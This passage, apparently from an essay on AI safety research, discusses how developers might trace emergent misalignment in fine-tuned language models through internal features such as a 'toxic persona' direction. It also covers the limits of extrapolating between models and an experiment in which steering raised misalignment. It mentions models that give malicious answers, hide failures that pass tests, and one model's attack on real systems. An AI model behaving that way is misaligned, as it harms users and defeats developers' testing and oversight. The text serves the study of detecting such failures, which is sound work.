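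The developer then compares the two models at those stages, preferably late ones that reflect everything before them. The extrapolator's circle returns if the developer needs the fine-tune's own misaligned answers to calculate its direction, because the comparison can then begin only after the fine-tune has failed. Haseeb and Tahir avoided this by running all three of their models on answers that the medical model had written. A developer can likewise run the fine-tune on the parent's failures, or monitor a feature already identified in the parent, as Wang and colleagues did.

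If the stages match, the developer removes the suspected cause in the fine-tuned model or replaces it with the parent's activity, then checks whether behaviour changes as it did in the parent. If the stages do not match, the developer should not carry over the repair. In the Olmo experiment, comparing the two directions would have given enough reason not to use one model's direction to repair the other.

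All of this takes more work than testing the fine-tune's behaviour, and it adds little if the failure is frequent and easy to provoke. It is more useful for models that have passed their tests. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 fine-tunes have passed and 50 of them hide a failure. An internal sign is present in 40 of those 50 and in 95 of the 950 sound ones. Among models with the sign, the chance of a hidden failure is

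40 / (40 + 95) = 30 per cent,

compared with 5 per cent for all 1,000 and about 1 per cent for models without it. That would not prove that any particular model is unsafe, but it would tell the developer which ones to test harder.

The figures for the sign have to come from models whose failures are already known, so applying them to a new fine-tune is itself an extrapolation. If the known models were trained on bad advice and the new one was trained on code, the sign may be absent even though the new model will fail. Wang and colleagues saw some evidence of such a difference, since the models fine-tuned on insecure code had the most distinctive pattern of features.

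They also describe their case as relatively easy. They knew which behaviour to look for and could produce it reliably, and the fine-tuning was brief. When they searched for changed features using only the fine-tuning data instead of the misalignment questions, the toxic persona feature still ranked among the top 100. But they do not know how well such a search would identify the cause of a failure nobody had noticed. After longer training, features learned from the parent model may no longer describe the new model well.

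None of these experiments used the most advanced models of 2026. The models with published parameters had at most 32 billion, and GPT-4o was already an older model by then. Tracing the cause of a failure that involves many actions, like Mythos 5's attack on real systems, is probably harder than tracing the cause of a malicious answer to a single question.

Using an internal cause to guide training can also change the mechanism, like the irrigation project in Steel's example. In an experiment Nadaf cites, Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the persona direction during fine-tuning, which one would expect to make it safer, but misalignment rose from 24 to 51 per cent. They attribute the rise to training compensating for the steering, much as rat livers compensated for compactin. They ran each condition only once, on one 7-billion-parameter model, so the result needs repeating. If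 it holds, a developer cannot assume that an internal sign will still indicate the same thing once training has worked against it.
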